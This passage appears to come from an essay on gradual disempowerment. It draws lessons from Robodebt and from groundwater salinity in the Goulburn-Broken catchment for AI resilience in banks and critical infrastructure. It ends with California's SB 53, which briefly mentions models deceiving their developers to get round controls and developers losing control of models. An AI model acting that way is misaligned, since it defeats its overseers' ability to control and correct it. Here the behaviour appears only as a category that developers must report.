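Greggery (2023), who was senior counsel assisting the Commission, describes in *Justice for Robodebt* the two court cases that ended the scheme. In early 2019 a university student, Ms Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. Human Services recalculated the debt at about $700, reduced it to zero, and argued over whether the court still had anything useful to decide. Within weeks Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case for a Ms Amato, whose debt the department could not reduce to zero by recalculating it. The government asked the Solicitor-General for advice, was told it would lose, and conceded.

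Complaints and newspaper stories didn't stop the scheme in 2017, but they were still useful. Victoria Legal Aid had seen many clients with false debts and asked a barrister, Peter Hanks, for advice. He presented his conclusions that year at a conference attended by government lawyers, and later worked on Masterton's case. An article by Carney helped prompt the law firm's 2018 advice.

However, the delay allowed many more reviews to go ahead. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews under the scheme before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. Four fifths of the reviews therefore came after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had, in the Commission's view, become apparent.

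### Whether the government drifted into it

Researchers have several theories of how organisations get into trouble slowly. Robodebt fits some of them better than others.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a creeping crisis as a threat, developing over time and space, to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it varies, and the authorities do too little about it. Robodebt's pilots foreshadowed its problems. Attention surged in January 2017, and the Ombudsman's report then gave ministers an answer to their critics.

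Boin and colleagues also warn that dealing effectively with a symptom can draw attention away from the cause, which keeps growing. Human Services treated a symptom whenever it corrected one person's debt without changing the method. But "creeping" does not quite describe the launch. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it used to review in a year.

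In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how organisations can move towards danger without anyone choosing to. He imagined an organisation moving within three boundaries. It runs out of money if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and it has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways of working to stay away from the second. Both pressures push the organisation towards the third, which is also the hardest to see because people may notice it only after they have crossed it.

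The pressures on Human Services were much like this. Ministers wanted savings, manual reviews took a lot of staff time, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The Commission describes a sense of pressure passing down through management. But if the law was the boundary, the department didn't drift towards it unknowingly, because lawyers had pointed it out in 2014 and the scheme was unlawful from its first day.

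The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to see a departure from their own standards as normal. Something similar happened with averaging. Officials had long used it in a limited way, often when the person agreed that it matched their real income, so it was familiar by the time software applied it to everyone who failed to explain a mismatch. According to Greggery, the Commission also found a practice of leaving unwelcome legal advice in draft.

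Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, describes a drift into failure, in which people take small steps that make sense to them but together make a system unsafe while it still seems to work. This account assumes that people act more or less in good faith, and some of those involved in Robodebt did not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015 and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four others of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister.

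Drift therefore explains how the scheme lasted better than it explains how it started. A few people hid the legal problem, while many more worked under pressure, trusted what colleagues told them or left a difficult question to somebody else. Better monitoring might have helped the larger group, but it would have done little about officials who already knew what was wrong. Stopping them took somebody outside the department with the power to do it.

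### Signals somebody could have watched

A common objection to theories of drift is that drift is easy to see only afterwards. Anyone who knows that a scheme ended in disgrace can search its files for the small steps that led there. Plenty of other organisations cut costs, rush launches and leave advice in draft, but nobody investigates them because nothing went badly wrong. If a theory fits every organisation under pressure, a supervisor can't use it to decide which one to inspect.

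The objection is weaker for Robodebt than for most disasters, because lawyers identified the central problem in 2014, before anyone had been harmed. Still, a supervisor needs more practical guidance than a reminder to listen to lawyers. The best reply to the objection is to name a signal that was available at the time and the value at which the scheme should have been stopped.

The reply rate was one such signal. If only 40 per cent of people make contact, the software will probably average the income of most of the rest. By 27 January 2017 it had done so for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. If a rule written in 2015 had banned automatic debts unless at least 80 per cent of people replied, the pilots would have failed it and the department could not have launched the scheme in that form. A similar rule could have required a public legal review after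 ten tribunal rulings against the same method.

The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reported that the tribunal had set aside 960 of 2,699 debt decisions in the year to March 2017. This overall rate is a poor signal of how well Robodebt's averaging worked, because only about 4 per cent of the appeals concerned debts from data-matching, according to a note in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt appeal outcomes, March 2016 to March 2017* (2017). A useful measure would have counted those cases separately and allowed for the many people who never appealed because they couldn't tell from the notice how the department had calculated the sum.

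Someone also has to be willing to act on the signal. Human Services had the reply rates and the rulings but did not act on them. If the department could have set, measured and waived a limit by itself, it would probably have ignored that limit as it ignored the legal advice.

### Drift in organisations that use AI

Robodebt's central calculation was simple division. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that organisations building and using AI are repeating the mistakes behind the Challenger disaster and others. They describe workplaces where nobody wants bad news, everyone is always rushed and internal controls are weak. They also stress that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so a model's high benchmark score doesn't establish that the whole system is safe.

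One of their examples closely resembles averaging. An American healthcare model was meant to find the patients who most needed extra care, and it used the cost of their past treatment to estimate how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but had not seen that their choice of measure would cause it. Both systems used a convenient number in place of the one that mattered, which harmed people with unusual circumstances.

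Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts and a culture that tolerates habitual critics. Colleen Taylor, the Human Services employee in the table, was such a critic. She told the head of the department that the head's message to staff was misleading. Taylor could do this because she knew how the scheme worked. Someone who has only approved an AI's decisions may be unable to tell that the method has changed, much as pilots in the NASA simulator followed a faulty altimeter.

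These arguments rest on past disasters and known cases of harm from AI, so they are more useful for identifying dangerous conditions than for estimating how often those conditions lead to harm. Kroll and colleagues also think that talk of existential risk from hypothetical future AI distracts from how harm arises in real organisations. That objection partly applies to gradual disempowerment, although it too places the danger in incentives and institutions.

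A more accurate system could be harder to challenge than Robodebt was. At a hypothetical benefits agency, AI makes a million decisions a year and gets 98 per cent of them right. At first, staff check every decision. They find few mistakes, so the agency has them check one in ten, then one in a hundred, and finally gives them other work. Each step is reasonable on the evidence available. The agency still makes 20,000 wrong decisions a year, but they have different causes and affect people who have never met. Robodebt was crude enough for journalists to explain and for a court to reject in a single declaration, but no such declaration would fix 20,000 unrelated errors.

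### What it took to contest the scheme

People on benefits have little economic power. They can't strike against the agency that pays them or switch to another one, and the government would have saved money if they had stopped claiming. Yet they got the scheme stopped and their money back. This counts against the bleakest reading of Kulveit and colleagues, that institutions stop serving people they no longer need. It also supports Jedlička's complaint that such accounts leave out people fighting back.

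But the people charged had help in winning. Masterton and Amato had publicly funded lawyers, and their barrister knew benefits law well enough to see the flaw without relying on the department. Carney had judged such cases himself. The court could examine the government's argument independently, and the government obeyed the law once it had lost. Voters changed the government in 2022, and the new one set up the Royal Commission that August, which led to the larger settlement. If any of these people had depended on Human Services to judge whether averaging was correct, the department would have told them it was.

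Gradual disempowerment could remove this capacity even if the courts stayed open. People might keep the right to appeal while tribunals relied on AI to establish the facts, legal aid offices stopped training lawyers, and the last officials who had assessed a claim by hand retired. If the agency, the lawyer and the tribunal all used the same few models, they might make the same mistakes, and an appeal would then do little to correct them.

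AI could also make it easier to contest a decision. In 2017 many people couldn't work out where their debt had come from. Today they could give the notice and a few payslips to a language model, which would probably spot the averaging within minutes and write the appeal. That would have helped many people, but Human Services carried on even after hundreds of tribunal decisions had found the flaw, so better appeals matter only if they reach someone who can make the agency stop.

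Robodebt's victims also had a clear legal claim, because the law required the department to use actual fortnightly income and it had not. The applicants turned down by the bank's loan model might have no such claim. If the model is accurate and lawful, a court has nothing to correct, even if nobody outside the bank has any say over how it lends. The applicants would first have to get the law changed, which takes political influence.

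Most of the remedies proposed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) were meant to keep automated decisions open to challenge. It recommended a clear route to review for anyone affected, plain explanations of how such systems work, and public access to their rules so that independent experts could check them. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, and recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle.

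None of them would restore a failed service any sooner, so a regulator who looked only at hours of downtime would have no reason to ask for them. But a regulator could test appeals much as Google tested its software with planned outages. It could arrange for volunteers to receive decisions it knew to be wrong, then measure how many got them overturned, how long that took, and whether the agency corrected the same mistake for everyone else. Human Services would have failed the last part of that test for more than two years.

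## Irrigation in the Goulburn-Broken catchment

Human Services corrected individual debts without changing its method. Farmers and governments in south-eastern Australia had already managed water in much the same way for a century, mostly because they did not know what was happening underground. They built dams against drought and later installed pumps against waterlogging, and both worked. Meanwhile, the irrigation that the dams made possible helped raise salty groundwater towards the roots of the crops.

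### How the water table rose

The Goulburn-Broken catchment covers 2.1 million hectares of the state of Victoria, from forested mountains to flat plains beside the Murray River. *Resilience, Adaptability, and Transformability in the Goulburn-Broken Catchment, Australia* (Walker, Abel and colleagues, 2009) puts its population at 190,000 and its share of the state's export earnings at about a quarter. Much of this export income depends on irrigated dairy farms and orchards, and on the factories that process their produce.

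Before Europeans settled the area around 1830, deep-rooted trees and shrubs drew up enough water to keep the groundwater in balance. The water table, below which the ground is saturated, lay 20 to 50 metres down. Settlers replaced the trees with shallow-rooted crops and pasture, which let more rain sink in. They eventually cleared about 85 per cent of the native woodland in the middle of the catchment and 98 per cent on the lower plains. As the groundwater rose, it picked up salt stored in the soil. Once groundwater comes within about 2 metres of the surface, the soil draws it up and it evaporates, leaving its salt among the roots.

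Irrigation began in the 1870s. *Loss of Resilience, Crisis, and Institutional Change* (Anderies, Ryan and Walker, 2006) describes how drought and poor management ruined the first local schemes, after which the state took over the rivers. The first half of the twentieth century was unusually dry, and irrigators lobbied for more dams. Storage capacity in the catchment grew by 700 per cent. Farmers paid less for water than it cost to supply, so they had little reason to save it, and the water their pasture didn't use sank into the ground.

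The water table rose slowly. If it was 20 metres down in 1860 and 2 metres down in 1973, it rose by an average of 16 centimetres a year. People noticed high groundwater in a few places in the 1930s and 1940s, but they blamed the local soil and poor drainage.

The years from 1950 to 1975 were exceptionally wet. Heavy rain in 1973 and 1974 brought the water table to within 2 metres of the surface under more than a third of the irrigation region, cutting milk production and badly damaging fruit crops. Investigators later found that 274,000 hectares, more than half of the irrigation region, were at risk.

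Farmers and officials were surprised, but the rain only affected when the water table reached the surface. Anderies and colleagues modelled the water table and found that without the wet spells it would still have reached the surface in 1984, just 11 years later. In the model, clearing starts in 1860, and within about 12 years there are too few trees to keep the groundwater down permanently. Most people didn't see the result for another century.

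### What pumping could and could not do

According to Anderies and colleagues, people in the region looked for ways to save irrigated dairy farming and did not reconsider whether the region should depend on it. Farmers, the local community and government together spent about A$500 million on pumping out groundwater and wasting less irrigation water.

Pumping lowered the water table considerably, but the soil allowed it in only 30 to 40 per cent of the catchment. Disposing of the salty water was also a problem. Farmers could spread some of it on pasture, which concentrates the salt in the groundwater, or release some into the river up to a quota. Evaporation basins could take more, but they were expensive.

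In the model, much depended on acting early. In one set of simulations, people stop clearing when the water table on the lower plains reaches a chosen depth, and then let the trees grow back.

| Depth of water table when clearing stops | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 metres | 1912 | Water never reaches the surface |
| 10 metres | 1914 | Water reaches the surface around 2060 |
| 9 metres | 1920 | Water reaches the surface in 2006 |

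In the second case, enough trees have grown back by about 2030 to hold down a deep water table, but by then the water table has risen too high for them to stop it. Delay also increases the pumping needed. Without any replanting, protecting the lower plains takes 250 billion litres of pumping a year if it starts when the water table is 7 metres deep, and about 420 billion if it starts at 3 metres. Because the records of clearing are sparse, the exact years are less reliable than the general finding that a short delay can make the water table much harder to control.

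Farmers couldn't solve the problem by giving up irrigation either, even though irrigation had helped to cause it. They had come to need irrigation partly because the water washes salt down past the roots. Without it, salt builds up wherever the water table is within 2 metres of the surface, and the land becomes almost useless.

Drier weather after the late 1970s gave the region some relief, and water tables began to fall in the mid-1990s. By 2009 a long drought had made a shortage of irrigation water the more urgent worry.

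### Ten slow variables

The water table is one of ten slow variables that Walker and colleagues identify in the catchment. Others include tree cover, soil acidity, farm debt, the state of the canals and the presence of food processors. Several are linked. Rising groundwater or expensive water could bankrupt farms that have borrowed heavily. If enough farms failed, the dairies and canneries would probably leave, because they need fresh local milk and fruit. Each job in dairy processing supported about four more elsewhere in the region.

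Walker and colleagues report that governments responded to past droughts by building more storage, which made the region more dependent on irrigation and brought it closer to its limits. This resembles the levee effect, but with droughts instead of floods. They also cite a result from control theory that, in a simple class of systems, a control that reduces the effect of disturbances at one frequency must increase it at another. Nobody has proved this for whole societies, but a region that prepares very well for droughts that come every few years may be less ready for a wet decade that comes once in a lifetime.

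Walker, Pearson and colleagues (2010) point out that ordinary measures of success, such as farm production, do not reflect the risk of crossing a threshold of this kind.

The catchment now has a control tied to a slow variable, like the circuit breaker suggested earlier for delegation to AI. Country News' *Groundwater levels dropping in dry conditions* reports that monthly groundwater readings determine when the public pumps run. But this control manages the groundwater without limiting irrigation. A circuit breaker for AI could similarly fail to limit delegation. If a bank's underwriters failed a test of lending without the model, the bank might send them on a course and keep automating.

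### Resilience of what, to what, and for whom

Outage planners usually use "resilience" to mean quick recovery, whereas many ecologists use it to mean how much disturbance a system can take before it becomes a different kind of system. Neither meaning implies that the system is good. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, note that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient, and they ask researchers to specify the resilience "of what to what".

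A lake choked with algae is one example. Dead algae sink and rot, which uses up the oxygen near the bottom. The mud then releases phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Waterlogged land in the catchment sustains itself in a similar way. Tree roots work poorly in saturated soil, so lowering the water table takes more trees than keeping it low would have.

Resilience also depends on the period considered. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that iron axes helped early farming societies survive by letting them clear more forest and grow more food. But eventually too little forest remained for the soil to recover between crops.

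Dornelles, Boyd and colleagues (2020) also ask "for whom" in *Towards a bridging concept for undesirable resilience in social-ecological systems*. In the catchment, dams protected irrigators from drought, while altered river flows damaged wetlands. Settlers had already dispossessed the Aboriginal inhabitants, who had lobbied for control of their traditional lands but made no significant gains by 2009. Walker and colleagues rate the political influence of future generations as negligible.

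Researchers call the persistence of a harmful state undesirable resilience. Oliver, Boyd and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming undesirable resilience in the global food system*, argue that protecting today's supply chains from shocks can give a few vested interests short-term security while harming society in the long term. They look for its causes in knowledge, economics and regulation, culture, and the physical environment. Dornelles and colleagues define undesirable resilience more broadly, as dynamics that make people more vulnerable or hinder a change towards sustainable development. They prefer the term "lock-in" and distinguish whether a change is technically reversible from whether anyone could plausibly reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki's test of whether delegation is reversible in practice combines both questions.

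All these definitions rest on a value judgement that ecology can't make. A hydrologist can estimate when groundwater will kill an orchard, but not whether a century of milk, fruit and jobs was worth the lost wetlands. Dornelles and colleagues accept this and want researchers to state their values openly.

The same difficulty arises with AI. Someone who would happily give up any say over lending for cheaper loans would see nothing undesirable in a fully automated bank that never fails. The best reply is that people without influence can't correct the bank if it later stops serving them. This reply doesn't require agreement on what good lending is, but someone could accept it and still think the cheaper loans were worth the risk.

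People's values may also change along with the system, and Walker and colleagues count the balance of values as one of their ten slow variables. A generation that grew up with automated decisions might say it was content. It would be hard to tell from a survey whether people had thought about it and changed their minds or had just got used to a loss.

### Too much control

The ecologists C. S. Holling and Lance Gunderson describe change in such systems as an adaptive cycle with four phases. A system first grows quickly, then enters a long conservation phase in which its resources get tied up, leaving less and less room for anything new. A shock eventually breaks these ties in a short release phase. In the last phase, people or species reorganise what is left, sometimes in a new form.

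In 2009 Walker and colleagues placed the catchment late in the cycle's conservation phase, with more and more rules and agencies used to hold the arrangement together. They expected the arrangement to break down and change into something else. But Carpenter and colleagues regard the cycle as a useful metaphor rather than a testable hypothesis. It gives no date for the breakdown, so another fifty years without change would not disprove the prediction.

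*Adaptive Capacity and Traps* (Carpenter and Brock, 2008) presents a formal model of how systems get stuck. In a rigidity trap, strong controls reinforce one another and leave no flexibility to adapt. As control increases, the capacity to adapt declines and the risk of a catastrophic breakdown rises. In a poverty trap, connections are so loose that people can't bring together the ideas and resources to solve a problem. Shocks may pull a system out of a poverty trap by producing bursts of adaptive capacity.

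The catchment looks more like a rigidity trap. It had plenty of money and organisation, but its canals, water rights and debts all favoured continued irrigation. A bank with two AI providers, long contracts and no underwriters would be in a similar position. Its customers might be closer to a poverty trap if each had a complaint but no organisation to help press it.

### What to measure for AI

Delegating work to AI is like clearing the trees, and failover is like building the dams. In the model, clearing enough of the middle catchment would eventually have raised the groundwater even without irrigation on the plains. Similarly, people lose skills by delegating work whether or not the AI has a backup. Failover may do more harm by encouraging firms to depend on AI, as the dams encouraged farmers to depend on cheap water.

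Several quantities could play the part of the water table.

| Possible slow variable | What people measure now |
|---|---|
| Skill without AI | A few studies of pilots, doctors and students, but little regular testing |
| Staff who could take over | Headcounts and employment figures, which don't show who could work without AI |
| Competing institutions | Numbers of firms and market shares, but these can hide rivals' use of the same model |
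| Governments' reliance on taxes from labour | Public accounts in many countries, though income tax figures can include income from capital |

The last of these has the best data and bears directly on Kulveit and colleagues' argument that states listen to people partly because they need tax revenue from them. But it may be slow to react. Labour's share of American GDP has long been stable, so tax figures are unlikely to show much yet. A steady figure could also mean that nothing is wrong.

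In the model of the catchment, tree cover passed its limit about a century before the water table reached the surface. This suggests looking for a measure that changes well before the loss is visible. For a bank, that measure may be the number of trainees. A bank that stops hiring trainees can still have almost as many experienced underwriters five years later, then lose most of them to retirement within a few years.

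The comparison is weaker on thresholds. The 2-metre limit depends on the structure of the soil, and anyone can check it with a well. No comparable figure exists for human influence, and the threshold in Park and colleagues' model of skill is still a hypothesis. There may be no threshold, in which case influence would decline smoothly and people could recover it, with gradually increasing effort.

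### Ways out of a trap

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #5 Social-ecological traps* (2016) says that piecemeal change is not enough to escape a trap. The New Jersey planning boards that cut floodplain building through ordinary zoning decisions are not a clear counterexample, because they were mostly keeping new houses off the floodplain, which is far easier than moving people who already live there.

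Walker and colleagues say a deliberate transformation would require people to see clear evidence that the present system can't last, and enough influential people to accept it. Governments would also have to stop funding infrastructure and drought relief that keep the old system going, change property rights, and compensate or retrain those who lose. Since nobody can know which new arrangement would be best, Walker and colleagues suggest agreeing first on the outcomes people don't want. A country could take the same approach to AI. Its citizens might never agree on the right amount of automated lending, but they might agree that they don't want any bank to be unable to lend without AI.

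Australia has made some of these changes. It separated water rights from land titles, so farmers can now sell water to others who can make better use of it, and it capped the total that users may take. In dry years, towns and irrigators still got water before the rivers did. The regional authority, Goulburn Broken CMA, also screens its own plans for this problem, using its *Resilience approach* to check whether an action "avoids new lock-ins" and preserves as much capacity for transformation as possible. A bank supervisor could check a plan for a second AI provider in the same way.

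These reforms are partial, and the catchment was still in its trap when Walker and colleagues studied it. Their list is therefore a reasoned proposal rather than a record of what has worked.

Oliver and colleagues recommend using the opening a crisis can provide to coordinate action on several fronts. The crisis of the 1970s led to new institutions and gave local people more responsibility for managing the catchment, but they used this responsibility to defend irrigated dairy farming. Anderies and colleagues identify other chances for change, such as the collapse of the first water trusts and the reforms of the mid-1980s. They think a larger change might have been possible if a political opening had come while the groundwater was still deep enough for cheaper remedies to work.

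Waiting for a crisis also means letting people get hurt, as the fruit growers were in the 1970s. Those with the most invested in the old system may be the best prepared to use the chance for change that a crisis creates. With AI, the crisis may also never come, and if it comes after people have lost the skills to do the work, they may have no choice but to ask for the AI back. A planned outage of all a bank's AI models could reveal its dependence on them with much less harm, while it still had underwriters whose skills it could build on.

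### Institutions worth making resilient

In Carpenter and colleagues' model, a clear lake can be as resilient as a polluted one. Some human institutions deserve to be made resilient, such as the legal aid services and courts that helped end Robodebt. A legal aid office would help people keep their influence if it could keep working through an AI outage, with lawyers able to read a file and find the flaw themselves.

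Walker and colleagues recommend preparing for unforeseen shocks by keeping reserves, duplicating some infrastructure, and spending more on leadership and education than strict efficiency would justify. For a bank, that could mean employing more underwriters than it needs this year. Nobody can predict which shock will require these reserves or how much they will save, which Walker and colleagues think is probably why so many regions let them run down.

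## Resilience rules for AI in banks and infrastructure

Banks have less freedom than regions to let their reserves run down, because regulators in Britain and the European Union require them to show that they could keep their most important services going through a serious disruption. These rules cover AI like any other technology, but each bank can mostly choose whether people or more machines would take over during a disruption.

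### What banks must already do

A British bank has to set an impact tolerance for each important service and list the staff, software, data and suppliers behind it. Shelby notes that the transition period ended in 2025, so banks now have to meet their tolerances rather than just work towards them. A model that supports an important service belongs on the list and in the bank's scenario tests.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to test their systems, classify incidents and report the major ones. An incident at a critical service usually counts as major if it crosses at least two of several thresholds, such as two hours of downtime, a tenth of the service's customers affected, or costs of €100,000. Smaller incidents with the same cause can together count as one major incident if they recur within six months.

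DORA also requires an exit plan for suppliers that support critical services. The bank must work out how it would move the work to another supplier or bring it back in-house, and must test the plan.

Both regimes let the authorities oversee suppliers that many banks depend on. Shelby expected Britain to include the big AI and cloud companies. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, counts nine suppliers designated by November 2026. The first four were the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. None of the nine mainly develops AI models, and the oversight covers only particular services. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

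UK financial firms increasingly depend on outside suppliers for AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Third parties supplied 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35 per cent two years earlier. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 94 per cent had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

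Forty per cent of the survey's respondents named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on their use of third-party AI. That answer combines hacking with outages, so it doesn't show how much each one holds firms back. Still, it suggests that finance is one of the sectors where better safeguards could lead firms to hand over more work to AI.

New AI rules may be coming. In July 2026, Shelby relied on the FCA's repeated statements that it would not write rules specifically for AI, but that same month PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA was calling for tougher rules. The Bank of England has also decided to include advanced AI in its 2027 resilience stress test. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes the test as covering sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption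 they cause, which treats AI mainly as an outside threat. Testing how a bank would cope for two weeks without any of the AI models it uses would reveal more about its dependence on AI.

### Shelby's five steps

Shelby thinks banks are managing AI under two barely connected sets of rules. Laws such as the EU's AI Act cover whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, while resilience rules cover whether a service survives when something fails. A bank's model-risk specialists usually handle the first set and another department handles the second. The two departments rarely share a list of the bank's AI systems, so a model can pass every fairness check without anyone working out what the bank would do if the model disappeared.

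He proposes an AI Resilience Framework to close this gap using procedures banks already have. A bank first finds every AI component behind each important service, including any hidden inside purchased software. It then sorts the components into four tiers by how critical they are and how easily it could manage without them. On the second measure, a component is *substitutable* if the bank could adopt another model or supplier in reasonable time, *degradable* if the service could fall back to a reduced or non-AI method, and *irreducible* if neither would work.

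| Tier | AI component | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | Critical, but degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for working without it and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Less critical but irreducible | Contain it and watch for its spread into critical services |
| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

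The third step extends impact tolerances to wrong answers as well as missing ones. The fourth concerns fallbacks, and the fifth is to assess each supplier's role across the whole bank. One company's model might do a minor job in each of ten departments, so nobody rates it as critical even though losing it would disrupt all ten at once.

Shelby considers the fourth step the most important and the one banks most often neglect. He writes that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Banks often cite human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if the bank employs enough people who can do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep their skills. If the bank has closed the old department or let its skills fade, he calls the fallback fictional and moves the model to Tier 1, regardless of what the bank has documented.

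This is much closer to protecting human influence than a limit on downtime. Shelby also anticipates the levee effect. In one of his examples, a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a call centre that could take over. He thinks the main danger is that the bank will be tempted to shrink the call centre until it can no longer handle the calls, which would quietly turn a Tier 2 dependency into a Tier 1 one.

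But the framework does not require the backup to be human. A critical model belongs in Tier 2 if the bank can replace it with people, an old scoring formula or another company's model. Shelby says the single most valuable contribution software architects can make is to design systems so that suppliers are easy to swap. A bank that followed this advice and rehearsed the switch between two AI providers every month could stay in Tier 2 even if it closed its call centre and had nobody left who could answer the phone. That makes sense for continuity, which is all the framework is meant to provide.

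### A loan model that is never down

Shelby's most useful example is the loan model that goes wrong without stopping, as described near the start with the hypothetical bank. Some invented numbers show how long this could last. Among the bank's existing customers, 5 per cent of those whom the model gives a 5 per cent chance of defaulting do default. The bank then enters a new market. Customers there who get the same score actually default 12 per cent of the time. If *s* is the new customers' share of the people with that score, their overall default rate is

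5% × (1 − *s*) + 12% × *s*

Suppose that the bank has decided to treat the model as failed if this rate goes above 7 per cent, and that *s* rises by 2 percentage points a month.

| Months since the bank entered the market | New customers' share | Default rate at a predicted 5% | Downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% | None |
| 5 | 10% | 5.7% | None |
| 15 | 30% | 7.1% | None |
| 27 | 54% | 8.8% | None |

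The loans made in month 15 are the first to exceed the limit. If it takes a year to learn whether borrowers will repay, the bank discovers the breach in month 27, when its new loans are even worse. Shelby recommends a check on the mix of applicants, which could raise an alarm in month 5, but it would show only that the applicants had changed, not that the model was misjudging them.

Underwriters could also help by deciding a random sample of the same applications without seeing the model's score. If their decisions increasingly differed from the model's, the bank would have a reason to investigate long before the defaults arrived. The underwriters might misjudge the new customers too, but probably in different ways. So a human fallback that handles real applications would also help the bank detect problems with the model, which a standby model left idle between outages would not.

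Shelby admits that banks will find a rented model much harder to monitor than one they run themselves, because the developer may change it without telling them. His paper is a proposal with worked examples, so there is no evidence yet on how banks do after adopting it.

### Power, water and a reserve of workers

For critical infrastructure, the argument is more about whether anyone could still step in than about lending tolerances. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), compares the spread of AI in American infrastructure with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. A bank whose AI fails might send a customer a needless fraud alert, but a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water. AI also depends on infrastructure, because data centres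 need electricity, water and telecommunications.

In their preface, they warn about gradual disempowerment and link it to outages. They expect AI to displace human labour step by step, which will increase reliance on it and leave "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course". They want operators and governments to act now, before AI becomes so embedded that changing course is prohibitively expensive. The model of the Goulburn-Broken catchment supports acting early for much the same reason.

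However, a grid operator who can override a bad command during a blackout may still be unable to return the grid to human operation. That would take enough trained people to run the grid for years, and someone with both the authority and the wish to ask them to do it. An emergency override can therefore satisfy a resilience inspector even where returning to human operation has become impossible.

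In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that resilience depends on limiting AI's autonomy, because AI copes with uncertainty that resembles its training data but struggles with cascading failures and crises. They set out four modes of human oversight and match them to infrastructure sectors according to the task's complexity, its risk and how severe the consequences could be. Shelby's framework, by contrast, lets a bank automate as much as it likes if the fallback works.

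By contrast, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, aims in part to get more AI into the defences. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to the US government, mostly about attackers using AI against industrial equipment. Using more AI in defence may well be necessary, since people can't respond at the speed of an automated attack, but a programme for resilience against AI would then also increase what people delegate to it.

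The clearest proposal for keeping people is in Price (2026), *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND. Price starts by noting that nobody knows when AI will take over which jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and ten years later that advice looks premature. Even a wrong forecast can discourage training, as Kulveit and colleagues also warn.

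Price's example is COBOL, an old programming language that many American government systems still use. Introductory courses rarely teach it, so fewer programmers now know it. When 24 million people lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. Price wants training, records of how to do the work, and programmes to maintain skills. These would amount to a reserve force for essential jobs.

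The states hadn't planned a reserve of programmers and were lucky that the retired ones were still alive. Retired programmers can rescue a system only once or twice before there are none left. Price's argument is about delivering services whatever happens with AI, but a reserve like this would also help protect human influence, because a government that wanted to take work back from AI would need the same people.

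### What the resilience money buys

The phrase "AI resilience" became popular in 2026. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for it rose by 4,500 per cent in a year. The more than 50 experts who gave her their views did not entirely agree on a definition. People who restore lost data use it to mean recovering after an AI agent deletes something, security teams use it to mean controlling what agents can access, and governance teams use it to mean having proof to show a regulator.

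Woollaston also reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The foundation announced a $25 billion commitment in October 2025 that also covered medical research, so if this is the same money, only part of it is for resilience. OpenAI compared the resilience part to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet.

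None of the three meanings Woollaston's experts gave requires an organisation to keep people who could do the AI's work. Societal resilience is broader and could include keeping those people, or legal aid, or a reserve of workers like Price's. A funder who wanted to protect human influence would have to say so in the grant conditions, because recovery software and security tools are easier to sell and much easier to test.

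### Incidents that nobody would report

California and New York have laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers deaths and injuries that follow unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or a loss of control over the model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report cases in which a model deceives them to get round controls in a way that makes such a risk materially greater.

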